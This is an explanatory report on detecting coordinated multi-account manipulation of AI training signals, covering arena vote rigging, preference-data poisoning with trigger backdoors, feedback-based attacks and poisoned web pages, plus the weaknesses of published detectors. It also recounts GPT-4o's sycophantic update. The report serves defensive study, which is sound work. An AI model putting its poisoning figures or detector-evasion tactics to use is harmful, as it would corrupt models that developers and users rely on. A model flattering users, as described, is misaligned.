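# Detecting Coordinated Multi-Account Influence on AI Training Signals

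## One actor behind many accounts, and the AI training signals within reach

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. Pretraining uses trillions of words of text, much of it from the open web. Developers then adjust the model using people's judgements of its answers. Both stages rely on people the developer has mostly never met. A training signal is any outside contribution, such as a label, a rating, a vote or a page of text, that changes what a model learns or which model a developer picks.

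Developers generally assume that these signals come from many separate people, but this can be wrong. An operator, meaning a person or organisation that controls a set of accounts or sites, may contribute under fifty names and be counted fifty times. Each account that an operator passes off as an independent person is a Sybil account. The broader term "coordinated group" covers any accounts that act on a common plan, whether one operator runs them all or several people collude. How hard such groups are to find depends primarily on what the collector of a signal knows about the people who supply it.

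### Four routes into a model

A paid annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use collections of these records, called preference data, to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and those scores guide further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the language model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them according to its reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The annotator's choice influences the language model indirectly but widely, because the reward model also scores answers that no annotator has read.

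This route is still in use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data made by vendors and by experienced professionals. These workers are paid, so each presumably has a payment record, a login and a work history. OpenAI does not disclose how much of that its vendors keep or pass on. The pool of workers can be small. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 143 contributors behind the 338,704 conversations of Anthropic HH, a well-known public preference dataset. That is nearly 2,400 conversations each on average, enough to give a detector plenty of history on each person and to give each person considerable influence over the data.

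An ordinary user's thumbs-up can enter training more directly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, using an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and did not attribute the problem to a bad actor.

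The company that runs a chatbot usually knows which account submitted a rating, but the people who train on that rating may not. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years, but de-links it from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This helps privacy but makes detection harder, because a search for coordinated raters needs to know which ratings came from the same account. The search would have to run before the de-linking or use a substitute identifier, and Anthropic describes neither.

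The third route is through an arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The best known, now called Arena and earlier LMArena or Chatbot Arena, shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people are welcome to cast as many votes as they like, but only those cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists publicity, funding, users' choice of model and ultimately revenue among the things the ranking affects.

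Arena votes also feed back into model development. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may test several unreleased variants of a model, see the results privately, and receive conversation data to help them improve it. A vote can thus help decide which variant a company releases, and the conversation around it can become training material. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of the site, estimates that training on arena data can significantly improve a model's rank. It also describes the private testing as an advantage that a few large developers enjoyed.

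Arena can see a fair amount about a voter. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers email addresses, third-party logins, IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections on the internet), device details, rough location and access times. But LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* allowed people to use the service without registering, with some features withheld, so some of these details may be missing. When looking for anomalies, Chiang and colleagues treated each IP address as one user, which merges people who share a connection and splits a person who uses two. Their data from January 2024 also show little history per user, with 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, or fewer than three each on average. Most of this information stays with Arena, which says it de-identifies the data it shares with developers.

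Of these training signals, crawled web pages are the least connected to their authors. Anthropic and OpenAI both list Common Crawl, a public repository of crawled pages, among their sources, and both also run their own crawlers. Crawling a page doesn't require its author to sign in, so the collector has only a web address and whatever the server sent back. Some of that information can be lost before training. Common Crawl distributes the raw server responses in one kind of file, computed metadata such as headers and links in another, and extracted plain text in a third. A developer who starts from the plain text has the words and their web address, but not the links or server details that might connect two sites. The raw files include the server's IP address, but the searchable index omits it, as AlexAR (2023) complained on Common Crawl's forum in *Best approach to get IP address and hostname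 from robotstxt*. If a page names an author, that name is also just text supplied by the site's owner.

### From votes to scores

Arena converts votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assigns each competitor one score, chosen so that differences between scores predict how often one beats the other. On the scale that Arena uses, borrowed from the Elo ratings of chess, the probability that model A with score a beats model B with score b is

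P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Equal scores give a win probability of one half, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score gap is 400 × log10(1.5), about 70 points. If one operator then adds ten votes for B under ten names, the count becomes 60 to 50, the odds fall to 1.2, and the gap drops to about 32 points. The formula doesn't account for who voted, so one operator's ten votes have the same effect as votes from ten separate people.

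Real arenas fit dozens or hundreds of scores at once from far more votes, so ten votes would have much less effect there. But the competitors often have similar scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's site in early May 2026, and equates this with a 53% chance that the first model beats the fiftieth. By the formula above, a 50-point gap gives 57%, and 53% corresponds to a gap of about 21 points, so one of the paper's two figures must be wrong. With either figure, a modest amount of manipulation could move a model past many rivals, though the amount needed for each signal has to be measured.

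### Why a collector cannot simply exclude extra identities

The obvious remedy, admitting each person only once, is harder than it sounds, as the computer scientist John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that do not know each other share storage or computation and guard against bad participants by relying on several computers at once. He distinguished an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the persistent name it presents. A computer on the network receives only messages, so it has to infer from them whether two identities belong to two entities.

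Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, the only direct test is to set a task that one entity could not do alone. For instance, the computer could send every identity its own mathematical puzzle and demand an answer within a time limit. Douceur proved two limits on such tests:

- An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop, the owner of a hundred laptops passes a hundred times.
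- Unless the tests all take place simultaneously, a single entity can present as many identities as it likes, because it can finish one puzzle and reuse the same machine for the next.

Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers does not help much. If q vouchers are enough for admission, then q bad entities, or fewer with comparable resources, can get q identities accepted and use them to vouch for any number of fictitious ones. Even a bad entity with minimal resources can obtain many identities if the honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, because it can present a different identity to each group of q participants. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 100, it obtains 100 identities. Douceur concluded that the conditions for safety (nearly equal resources, simultaneous testing across the whole system, and more required vouchers than bad participants) are unrealistic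 at large scale. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later review of 90 papers, found no general solution.

I think the part about resources carries over almost unchanged to people rating chatbots, with human effort in place of computing power.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* lists bot protection and rate limits among Arena's defences. Both are resource tests in Douceur's sense. They make each extra identity harder to create, but because voters arrive at all hours, an operator can pass the same test again the next day with another account.

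The part about authority applies less well here. A developer or an arena is itself a central party, and it can rely on others who have already checked people, such as a payroll department, a phone company or Google's login. Douceur allowed for this but warned that systems that use IP addresses as identities depend, often implicitly, on whoever assigns the addresses, and that a technical change elsewhere can remove the protection. His proof also covers only admission, leaving open whether a collector can recognise Sybil accounts later from their behaviour.

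### Coordination and agreement

If forty accounts all prefer the same model, one operator may control them all. The accounts may instead belong to forty real people who were paid to vote as a buyer wished. These people have their own devices and genuine identity documents, so they would all pass an identity check. A third possibility is an open campaign, in which the model's fans ask each other on a forum to vote. The fans are coordinated because they follow a common plan, but they hide nothing and may mean every vote, so whether to discount their votes is more a question of policy than of detection. Finally, the forty people may never have heard of each other and simply agree.

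Independent voters often agree, and their agreement can look suspicious. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to subsets of about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. Votes that shared a language or language family agreed far more than random subsets did. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. To someone who knew only the overall ranking, those votes might look like a campaign against Grok-4. However, the data don't identify voters, so a few prolific people could have produced some of the agreement.

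A detector therefore needs a null model of how independent contributors would behave, so that it can judge whether agreement is suspicious. Chiang and colleagues used a simple one, which assumes that a new user's vote on a pair of models will resemble past votes on that pair. An honest Arabic speaker whose votes differ from earlier ones could fail that test. A null model that took account of language would be fairer to such voters, but it would need enough past votes in each language.

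### Counting a detector's mistakes

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are truly coordinated, and recall is the share of truly coordinated accounts that the detector flags. Both measures can be used for any kind of bad account. Chiang and colleagues tried their test on 25 normal users and 25 anomalous users who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, so precision was 13/14 (93%) and recall was 13/25 (52%).

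The 93% precision depends on the base rate, the share of bad accounts before any test, which was set at one half. If 1% of 10,000 users were anomalous instead, a test with the same recall would find 52 of the 100. The test wrongly flagged one in 25 normal users, or 4%, so it would also flag 396 of the 9,900 normal users. Precision would fall to about 12%. The 4% rests on a single person, so the true figure could be much better or worse, but a detector with high precision on a balanced test set can still flag mostly innocent people in use.

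Investigators can combine four kinds of evidence. Behaviour is what accounts choose and when they act. Infrastructure is the devices, networks and payment details they share. Content is the text itself, whether prompts, written reasons or web pages. Effect is how far a group moves the result and who benefits. De-identification tends to destroy the first two unless the collector keeps a pseudonym for each account. A developer who has only the training data can still see content and effect.

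## How few fake contributions move each signal

The size of the group a detector must find depends on how many contributions the operator needs. Researchers have estimated that number for arenas, preference data and pretraining text, usually by adding, removing or changing records in a dataset and recomputing the result. None of the arena studies tried to shift a live ranking, and in 2025 the team running Chatbot Arena knew of no such attempt. Most of the simulations assumed that no fake votes would be blocked, so their estimates are closer to a minimum than to what an operator would need against working defences.

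### Votes for the favoured model

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a simulation on 1.7 million historical votes. The simulated attacker wanted to raise or lower one model's ranking and recognised that model's answers 95% of the time. It voted only when the model seemed to be present. The simulation counted these votes separately from interactions, which included every prompt the attacker submitted, even if it didn't vote.

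Moving a top-five model one place took 163 to 903 votes in six of eight cases. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125, although the paper's text says a one-place move takes fewer than 1,000. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes. That is about 0.2% of all votes in the arena but nearly 7% of the 47,703 this model had received, so a defender is much more likely to notice the change by checking each model separately. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and moved more easily. The last-placed model climbed four places with 381 votes.

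Those 3,127 votes required 206,000 interactions because the arena chooses which models to show. If each comparison, or "battle", shows two of the 129 models at random, a given model appears in about one battle in 65, so most battles are no use to the attacker.

The number of accounts an operator needs depends on how active each one is. At the average of 2.7 conversations per user in Chiang and colleagues' data, 206,000 interactions would take about 76,000 accounts, but at 1,000 interactions each, 206 accounts would be enough. A detector built to find many barely active accounts may miss a few very active ones, and vice versa.

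The number of interactions needed also falls sharply if the arena shows the favoured model more often, as it tends to do for new models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, report submitting 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena in October 2024 and voting "tie" every time to avoid favouring any model. Two models that their developer released two days later together supplied a fifth of the answers. With two answers per battle, each model appeared in roughly one battle in five. At that rate, 3,127 votes would take about 16,000 interactions instead of 206,000.

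### Why votes on other models count

An attacker need not waste the other battles. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, and at the best fit each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j) = Wᵢ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of battles between models i and j, and Wᵢ is the number of battles that model i won. A new vote between B and C changes the equations for both. The equation for any model that has battled B or C includes that opponent's score, so the model's own score also shifts slightly.

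Suppose A has beaten C in 60 of 100 battles, B has beaten C in 62 of 100, and A and B have never met. The formula given earlier puts A 70 points above C and B 85 points above C, so B leads A by 15. An operator now adds five votes for C against B. B's record drops to 62 wins in 105 battles and its lead over C drops to about 64 points, so A now ranks above B even though A took part in none of the new battles.

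*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more an attacker gains by using every battle instead of only those involving the target model. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who used only the target's battles raised it by 4 places on average, while one who used every battle raised it by about 10. These "votes" correspond to the interactions in the earlier simulation, since they include battles in which the target did not appear. Even when the simulation never showed the target, the attacker raised it by 5 or 6 places. A defender who checked only the votes cast for the model that benefits would then find nothing wrong.

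These results are weaker in some ways than the headline suggests. The abstract reports success with only hundreds of votes, but the averages above come from 20,000 votes. The target models started at around 92nd place, where a rise of ten places means much less than a rise from second to first. The attacker also knew the models' identities. When these were hidden in half of the battles, the gain fell to between 4 and 6 places.

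Fleisig and colleagues tested a wider set of strategies on about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Strategic voting on any pair lifted some models by up to 20 places, and a simpler rule that needs much less computation lifted them by up to 15. Two other strategies also gained up to 15 places:

- In strategic prompting, people choose prompts that suit the favoured model, for instance in a language it handles well, and then vote for the better answer.
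- In strategic nomination, someone submits copies of other models that lose to the favoured model but beat its rivals.

Together, a prompting campaign and nomination raised one model by 45 places, and neither method requires fake votes. Every vote in a prompting campaign can be sincere, so a test for dishonest votes would not flag them. Nomination needs no voting accounts beyond the arena's ordinary users.

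The largest rises took up to 10,000 votes or prompts, about 10% of the dataset. Rises of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, and prompting began to shift ranks at around 500 prompts. The best predictor of a large gain from strategic voting was the number of rivals within 50 points above the model. This matters more now that the top 50 models span 50 points or fewer, as Moondra and colleagues found. If a model has won half of 50,000 battles, about 145 extra wins raise its score by one point, which at that density moves it up at least one place on average.

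### Larger arenas

A bigger arena is safer because the number of fake votes needed for a given gain in rank grows roughly in proportion to its size. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its original size to double, always manipulating about 10% of it, and the gains in rank stayed much the same. Similarly, if every count in the example with A, B and C doubles, the operator needs ten votes instead of five for the same effect.

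Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. That figure extrapolates far beyond the tests, which used at most 200,000 votes, and the larger test reused existing battles. The live site also has about 300 models rather than 55, and crowding in the ranking could reduce the number of fake votes needed.

Moving up a single place took under 0.1% of votes in one study, while moving up two or three took nearly 2% in another, mostly because the studies count different things. In the first simulation, most one-place moves at the top took between 10,000 and 60,000 interactions, equal to 0.6% to 3.5% of the 1.7 million votes. Min and colleagues added 1.2%. When battles entered are counted, an operator in all three studies has to supply activity equal to roughly 1% to 4% of an arena's past votes to get a modest rise. This activity should be visible if the arena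 logs battles that end without a vote.

### Two ratings out of 57,477

In the most quoted result in this literature, removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found the two votes by searching for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. Both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and refits the ranking exactly, so the reported changes are certain, although smaller sets may exist.

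Nothing suggests that anyone cast those two votes in bad faith. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". Other arenas required more removals, from 18 of 10,501 votes for web development to 61 of 24,469 for search. MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with answers judged by experts, required a much larger share, 92 of 3,355.

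This kind of fragility doesn't mean an attack would be easy. An operator can add votes but can't delete other people's or choose which models the arena shows. The researchers could search all 57,477 votes, after they were cast, for the two that mattered most.

The fitting equation is another reason. In it, each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a strong model has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls its score up by 0.1 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.9. Deleting one such loss therefore raises the strong model's score as much as adding nine wins over the same opponent.

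*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared the two on the same votes. An attacker who could choose the pairs could change first place by adding nine votes. Choosing the winners as well made no difference, since nine votes that followed the existing ranking had the same effect. No detector could pick out nine such votes as suspicious. The leaders were so nearly tied that almost anything could have reversed them, and an arena would do better to report a tie.

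On the vision and web development arenas, by contrast, the search found removals that changed the leader but no set of additions, up to 5% of the votes, that did so. I would not treat this as strong evidence that these arenas are safe from added votes. For web development, the search needed 179 removals where Huang and colleagues needed 18, so it may well have missed workable additions too.

Careless voting can also look like manipulation. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a similar dataset with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. One rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. When they used 10% adversarial votes instead, all three rose at least four places. A five-place jump is therefore weak evidence of a campaign unless the arena can rule out an influx of careless voters.

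### Preference data

An attacker poisons preference data by adding or altering examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Studies of preference data usually measure the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training pairs.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organisation, favourably or unfavourably. They added 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to one public dataset and 3,500 pairs (1%) to another. The resulting reward models preferred the planted answers to the originally preferred ones between 80% and 95% of the time. Reward models trained on clean data did so 14% to 31% of the time for the first dataset and 62% to 67% for the second, so the attack made a much larger difference in the first. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed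 the attack.

The language model then learned from the poisoned reward model. In 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, subject and sentiment, the planted message appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers after three rounds of training, and the share was rising. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, it appeared in at least 95%. These results overstate what a group of annotators could do by labelling alone, because the planted answers were also in the data for the model's initial fine-tuning. A clean reward model seldom ranked the planted message highest among the early outputs. The researchers infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the language model already mentioned the subject in more than about 5% of its answers.

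In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested more models, 22 in all. They altered 3% of the pairs in Anthropic HH to make the models mention a chosen name or topic whenever a short trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Mentions rose by an average of under 1 percentage point for one model and 82 for another, with the rest in between, and larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally.

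Three per cent of that dataset is about 5,000 pairs, about as many as four average contributors out of its 143 would produce. A detector for annotation work may therefore need to find a handful of people with long histories rather than thousands of arena accounts. However, this attack rewrote the preferred answers, which an annotator who only chooses between two answers cannot do. A second attack was closer to what such an annotator can do. It swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of another dataset and added the trigger to those prompts. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by at most 12.

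Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5%. For one model and one company name, they fitted the relation

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of answers that mention the company and r is the poisoned share of the data. With a natural logarithm, which roughly matches the effect they measured at 3%, the company appears in 0.06% of answers at a dose of zero, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The equation points the other way: at 0.01% it predicts a relative increase of under 2%, and nearly all of the effect comes above 1%.

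Even with more poisoned data, the effect may not generalize fully. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of pairs trained two models to express a negative view of AI when certain content appeared in a prompt. The models' success rates on new prompts rose, but the behavior generalized only partially.

### Product feedback and web pages

The number of fake ratings needed is harder to estimate for feedback from ordinary users. One of the datasets in *Best-of-Venom* came from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit, so public voting can already become preference data with no annotator involved. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user, able only to write prompts and rate answers, could change a model trained on those ratings so that it gave other users invented facts or insecure code. Expressing this as a share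 of real feedback requires knowing how many ratings a developer collects and how heavily it weights them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents in pretraining data mattered more than their share. The models tested had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One person could write 250 pages and spread them over a few websites.

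The experiment tested only a narrow behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary web pages hardly ever contain such a phrase, so the poisoned documents had almost no competition. An operator who wanted to change what a model says about a well-known company would be competing with everything else written about it, so the figure of 250 may not apply. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the number stays constant for much larger models.

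The table compares the main results. Its shares have different bases, and the interactions include battles in which the attacker did not vote.

| Signal | Source | Effect | Contributions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | One place, top five | 163–903 votes in six of eight cases | 0.01–0.05% |
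| Arena votes | The same simulation | Fifth to first | 3,127 votes; 206,000 interactions | 0.2%; 12% |
| Arena votes | Min and colleagues | About 10 places, from around 92nd | 20,000 votes on any pair | 1.2% |
| Arena votes | Fleisig and colleagues | 2–3 places | Under 2,000 votes | Under 2% |
| Arena votes | Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 15–20 places | Up to 10,000 votes | About 10% |
| Arena votes, pairs chosen freely | Oyarhoseini and colleagues | New leader in a near-tie | 9 votes | 0.02% |
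| Preference data | Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model prefers planted answers 80–95% of the time | 2,000 or 3,500 pairs | 4.6% or 1% |
| Preference data | Fu and colleagues | Mentions rise by 1–82 points after a trigger | About 5,000 pairs | 3% |
| Product ratings | Hilel and colleagues | Invented facts or insecure code reach other users | One user's ratings | Unknown |
| Web text | Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | About 250 documents | 0.00016% for the largest model |

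## Testing one account's votes against the crowd

An arena that can link votes to accounts can check whether each account votes roughly as other people do. Chiang and colleagues published such a test for Chatbot Arena in 2024. It compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same two models, adds up how surprising the votes were, and flags the user if the total is too high.

### From single votes to a total

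The test gives each vote a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the user is an ordinary voter. A vote counts as 1 if the user preferred the second model of the pair and 0 if they preferred the first. If the arena already holds n votes on that pair, a new vote v gets

p = (1 + number of past votes ≥ v) / (n + 1)

Suppose the second model has won 24 of 99 battles. A new vote for it gets p = 25/100 = 0.25. A vote for the first model gets p = 1, because all 99 past votes are at least 0.

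Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, then turns the votes into one number:

M = −2 Σ ln p

If each p-value were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, M after j votes would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which has an average of 2j. The test flags a user whose M lies in the top α/5 of that distribution, where α is the false alarm rate the arena will accept. It divides α by five because it checks each user five times. The checks happen at random points between the first vote and the hundredth, so that people can't time their behaviour around them. Chiang and colleagues also tried more rigorous methods that allow for dependence between votes, but these had too little power to catch bad users.

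At α = 0.1, each check uses the top 2% of the curve. An account that casts ten votes, each with p = 0.25, reaches M = −2 × 10 × ln 0.25 = 27.7. The threshold for ten votes is about 35.0, so the account passes. If an investigator pools ten such accounts, their hundred votes give M = 277, and the test would flag the group because the threshold for a hundred votes is about 243.

### Why the threshold is so lenient

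The account in that example should not have passed on its own. If the weaker model wins 25% of the time, an honest voter would pick it ten times in a row with probability 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. The test misses this because the chi-squared curve applies only when p can take any value, and in a vote between two models p has only two possible values. An honest voter adds at most 0.74 to M per vote on average, but the threshold rises by about 2 per vote.

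Pooling doesn't always make up for this. The total can cross the threshold only if the votes add more than 2 each on average, which requires a typical p below 0.37. A model that trails its opponent by 50 points wins about 43% of the time, so a vote for it adds only 1.7. Arena's top 50 models span about 50 points, so an operator could push one of them past the others without crossing the threshold, however many votes or accounts an investigator pooled.

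The coding of votes creates another blind spot. A vote coded 0 always gets p = 1 and adds nothing, so a vote for a weak model counts only if that model is second in the pair. The arena could fix this by always coding a win for the weaker model as 1.

New models are harder to protect because they have few past votes. With n past votes on a pair, p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so the first vote on a pair always gets p = 1. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Spread evenly over 300 opponents, that is about three votes per pair, so p can't fall below about 0.25. Small arenas have a similar problem with all their models. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature with 20,832 votes on 47 models, or about 19 per pair. But that arena began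 with 102 participating researchers, so it had some check on who was voting before any analysis of the votes.

An exact calculation would solve the leniency problem, but pooling votes across accounts would still help. Suppose an account picks the weaker model in five of ten battles, and an honest voter again has a 25% chance of doing so in each battle. About 8% of honest voters would pick the weaker model at least that often, which is far too many to flag. Ten such accounts together have 50 such votes out of 100, and the probability that ten honest voters would reach that total is below one in a million.

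That figure holds only if the investigator chose the ten accounts without looking at how they voted. Chatbot Arena's 90,051 users in January 2024 could form about 10⁴³ different groups of ten, so a search through them would always find a group that looks suspicious. The investigator needs an independent reason to pool the accounts, such as a shared device or matching activity times.

### What the published trial measured

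For their trial on 50 users, Chiang and colleagues report a "90% true positive and 60-70% true negative rate". Those terms usually mean the shares of bad and good users that a test classifies correctly, which were 52% and 96% at α = 0.1. The reported figures instead match the share of flagged users who were bad (93%) and the share of cleared users who were good (24 of 36, or 67%). They attribute the missed bad users to people behaving abnormally only some of the time.

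The earlier estimate of 12% precision at a 1% base rate is also very uncertain, because the trial produced only one false alarm. A 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.1% to 20%, which corresponds to precision from 84% down to about 3%. The trial was too small for a reliable prediction of how many innocent people the test would flag on a live site.

It also didn't include any colluders. Nothing suggests that the anomalous users, with their repetitive or meaningless prompts, were trying to help a particular model. Catching them is useful, but an operator's accounts may have ordinary prompts and mostly ordinary votes. It is unclear why the test caught as many as it did. The published formula would rarely flag someone who voted by tossing a coin unless nearly every pair was extremely one-sided. Either these users voted more strangely than a coin-tosser would, or the code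 treated votes differently from the formula.

The normal users in the trial had each cast at least 50 votes, while the average user had fewer than three conversations. For someone who casts three votes, there is an 86% chance that all five random checks fall after their last vote, so that the test never examines them.

### Comparing an account with simulated voters

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test that avoids the chi-squared curve. The defender first uses historical votes to estimate how often a benign user votes for each model. For an account whose votes went to models x₁ to xₙ, the test computes

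T = −2 Σ ln Pr(xᵢ | benign)

A high T means an unlikely set of votes. The defender simulates many benign users with the same number of votes and flags the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as high. They face the same limited choices as real users, so the threshold is realistic.

In the paper's simulations, the test could detect an attacker who always voted for a target model and voted at random in other battles. An attacker who instead followed the public ranking in those other battles easily evaded detection. The target appears in only about one battle in 65, so nearly all the evidence comes from votes in battles without it.

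Min and colleagues got similar results when they ran the same test on their own simulated attacks. The test caught one of their two strategies for exploiting every battle, but when an attacker using that strategy mixed in some ordinary votes, detection accuracy fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The other strategy was hard to detect even without added ordinary votes.

The crowd's own opinion is also often weak. Moondra and colleagues fitted one ranking to all their votes, and the ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of them, so for most votes neither outcome would have been surprising. Honest people disagree even when one model is much better. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Ordinary users agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each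 other 79% to 90%.

A narrower check is to look for an account whose votes all help the same model. Fleisig and colleagues recommend this because an honest person's votes should help some models and hurt others. By chance, an account would vote for a particular model in 15 out of 15 evenly matched battles with probability 1 in 32,768. The defender doesn't know in advance which of about 300 models to look at, so the chance of a false alarm for that account is about 1 in 110. This is reasonable evidence, but if the model appears in one of every 150 battles, the account would have to vote in about 2,250 battles to produce it, or fewer if the model is new and the arena shows it more often. Fleisig and colleagues note that the check might require verified logins and would still work poorly if a group divided the votes among its members or if only some of a user's votes were strategic.

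Per-account tests can still make an attack more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the cost of an attack with N actions at

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + a fixed set-up cost,

where m is the number of actions an account can take before the arena stops it. A test that catches accounts after 100 actions instead of 200 doubles the number of accounts an operator needs. How much that matters depends on the price of an account, which is close to zero on a site that doesn't require people to log in.

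### Publishing a slightly wrong ranking

To catch attackers who hide by copying the public ranking, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests adding random noise to the published scores and keeping the true ones private. Honest users judge the answers in front of them, so their votes should still fit the true scores, while the attackers' votes should fit the published ones.

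The defender now has a specific prediction for each kind of voter and can compare them with a likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr(votes | copier) / Pr(votes | honest user)

No other test catches more copiers at the same false alarm rate, provided both sets of probabilities are right (this is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics). They may not be right here, because the paper estimates how often a user votes for a model by multiplying that model's chances of beating every other model, which gives far too much weight to the strongest models. Averaging those chances over the opponents the model meets would be closer to how people's votes are spread.

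Suppose model A truly leads model B by 20 points, but the published scores put B ahead by 30. Honest users prefer B in 47% of battles, while a copier who votes with the published odds chooses B in 54%. Each vote for B multiplies Λ by 1.15, and each vote for A multiplies it by 0.86. A copier would need to cast roughly 450 votes on pairs like this before the evidence reached 100 to 1. If the published gap were wrong by 200 points instead of 50, about 30 votes would be enough, but errors that large would make the ranking nearly useless to its readers.

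The paper finds the same trade-off in its simulations, where more noise made attackers easier to catch but also shifted more models. It measures the harm to honest readers as the average number of places that models move. This harm has probably grown as scores have bunched together. With 50 models within 50 points, a typical error of 10 points would move many of them several places, and developers who use the ranking for publicity would presumably object.

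The idea also conflicts with how Arena works. According to its April 2026 policy, the company has open-sourced its ranking code and releases a fraction of its data so that anyone can audit the results. Anyone who ran the code on enough released votes could recover something close to the true scores. Giving each user a different noisy version, as the paper suggests, would help less against an operator with many accounts, because the operator would see many versions. The noise exposes only people who copy the ranking, so it would not catch paid voters who judge most battles honestly.

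### Filtering votes

Some defences discard suspicious votes using simple rules. Min and colleagues tested a rule that ignores a user's next 200 votes after the user makes the same choice in many consecutive battles. Their attacker voted when the target model appeared and abstained otherwise. The rule removed 80% of this attacker's gain in rank, even when the threshold was 100 identical choices. If the target appears in one battle out of 65, such an attacker has about a one-in-five chance of abstaining from at least 100 battles in a row after each vote, so its abstentions often trigger the rule.

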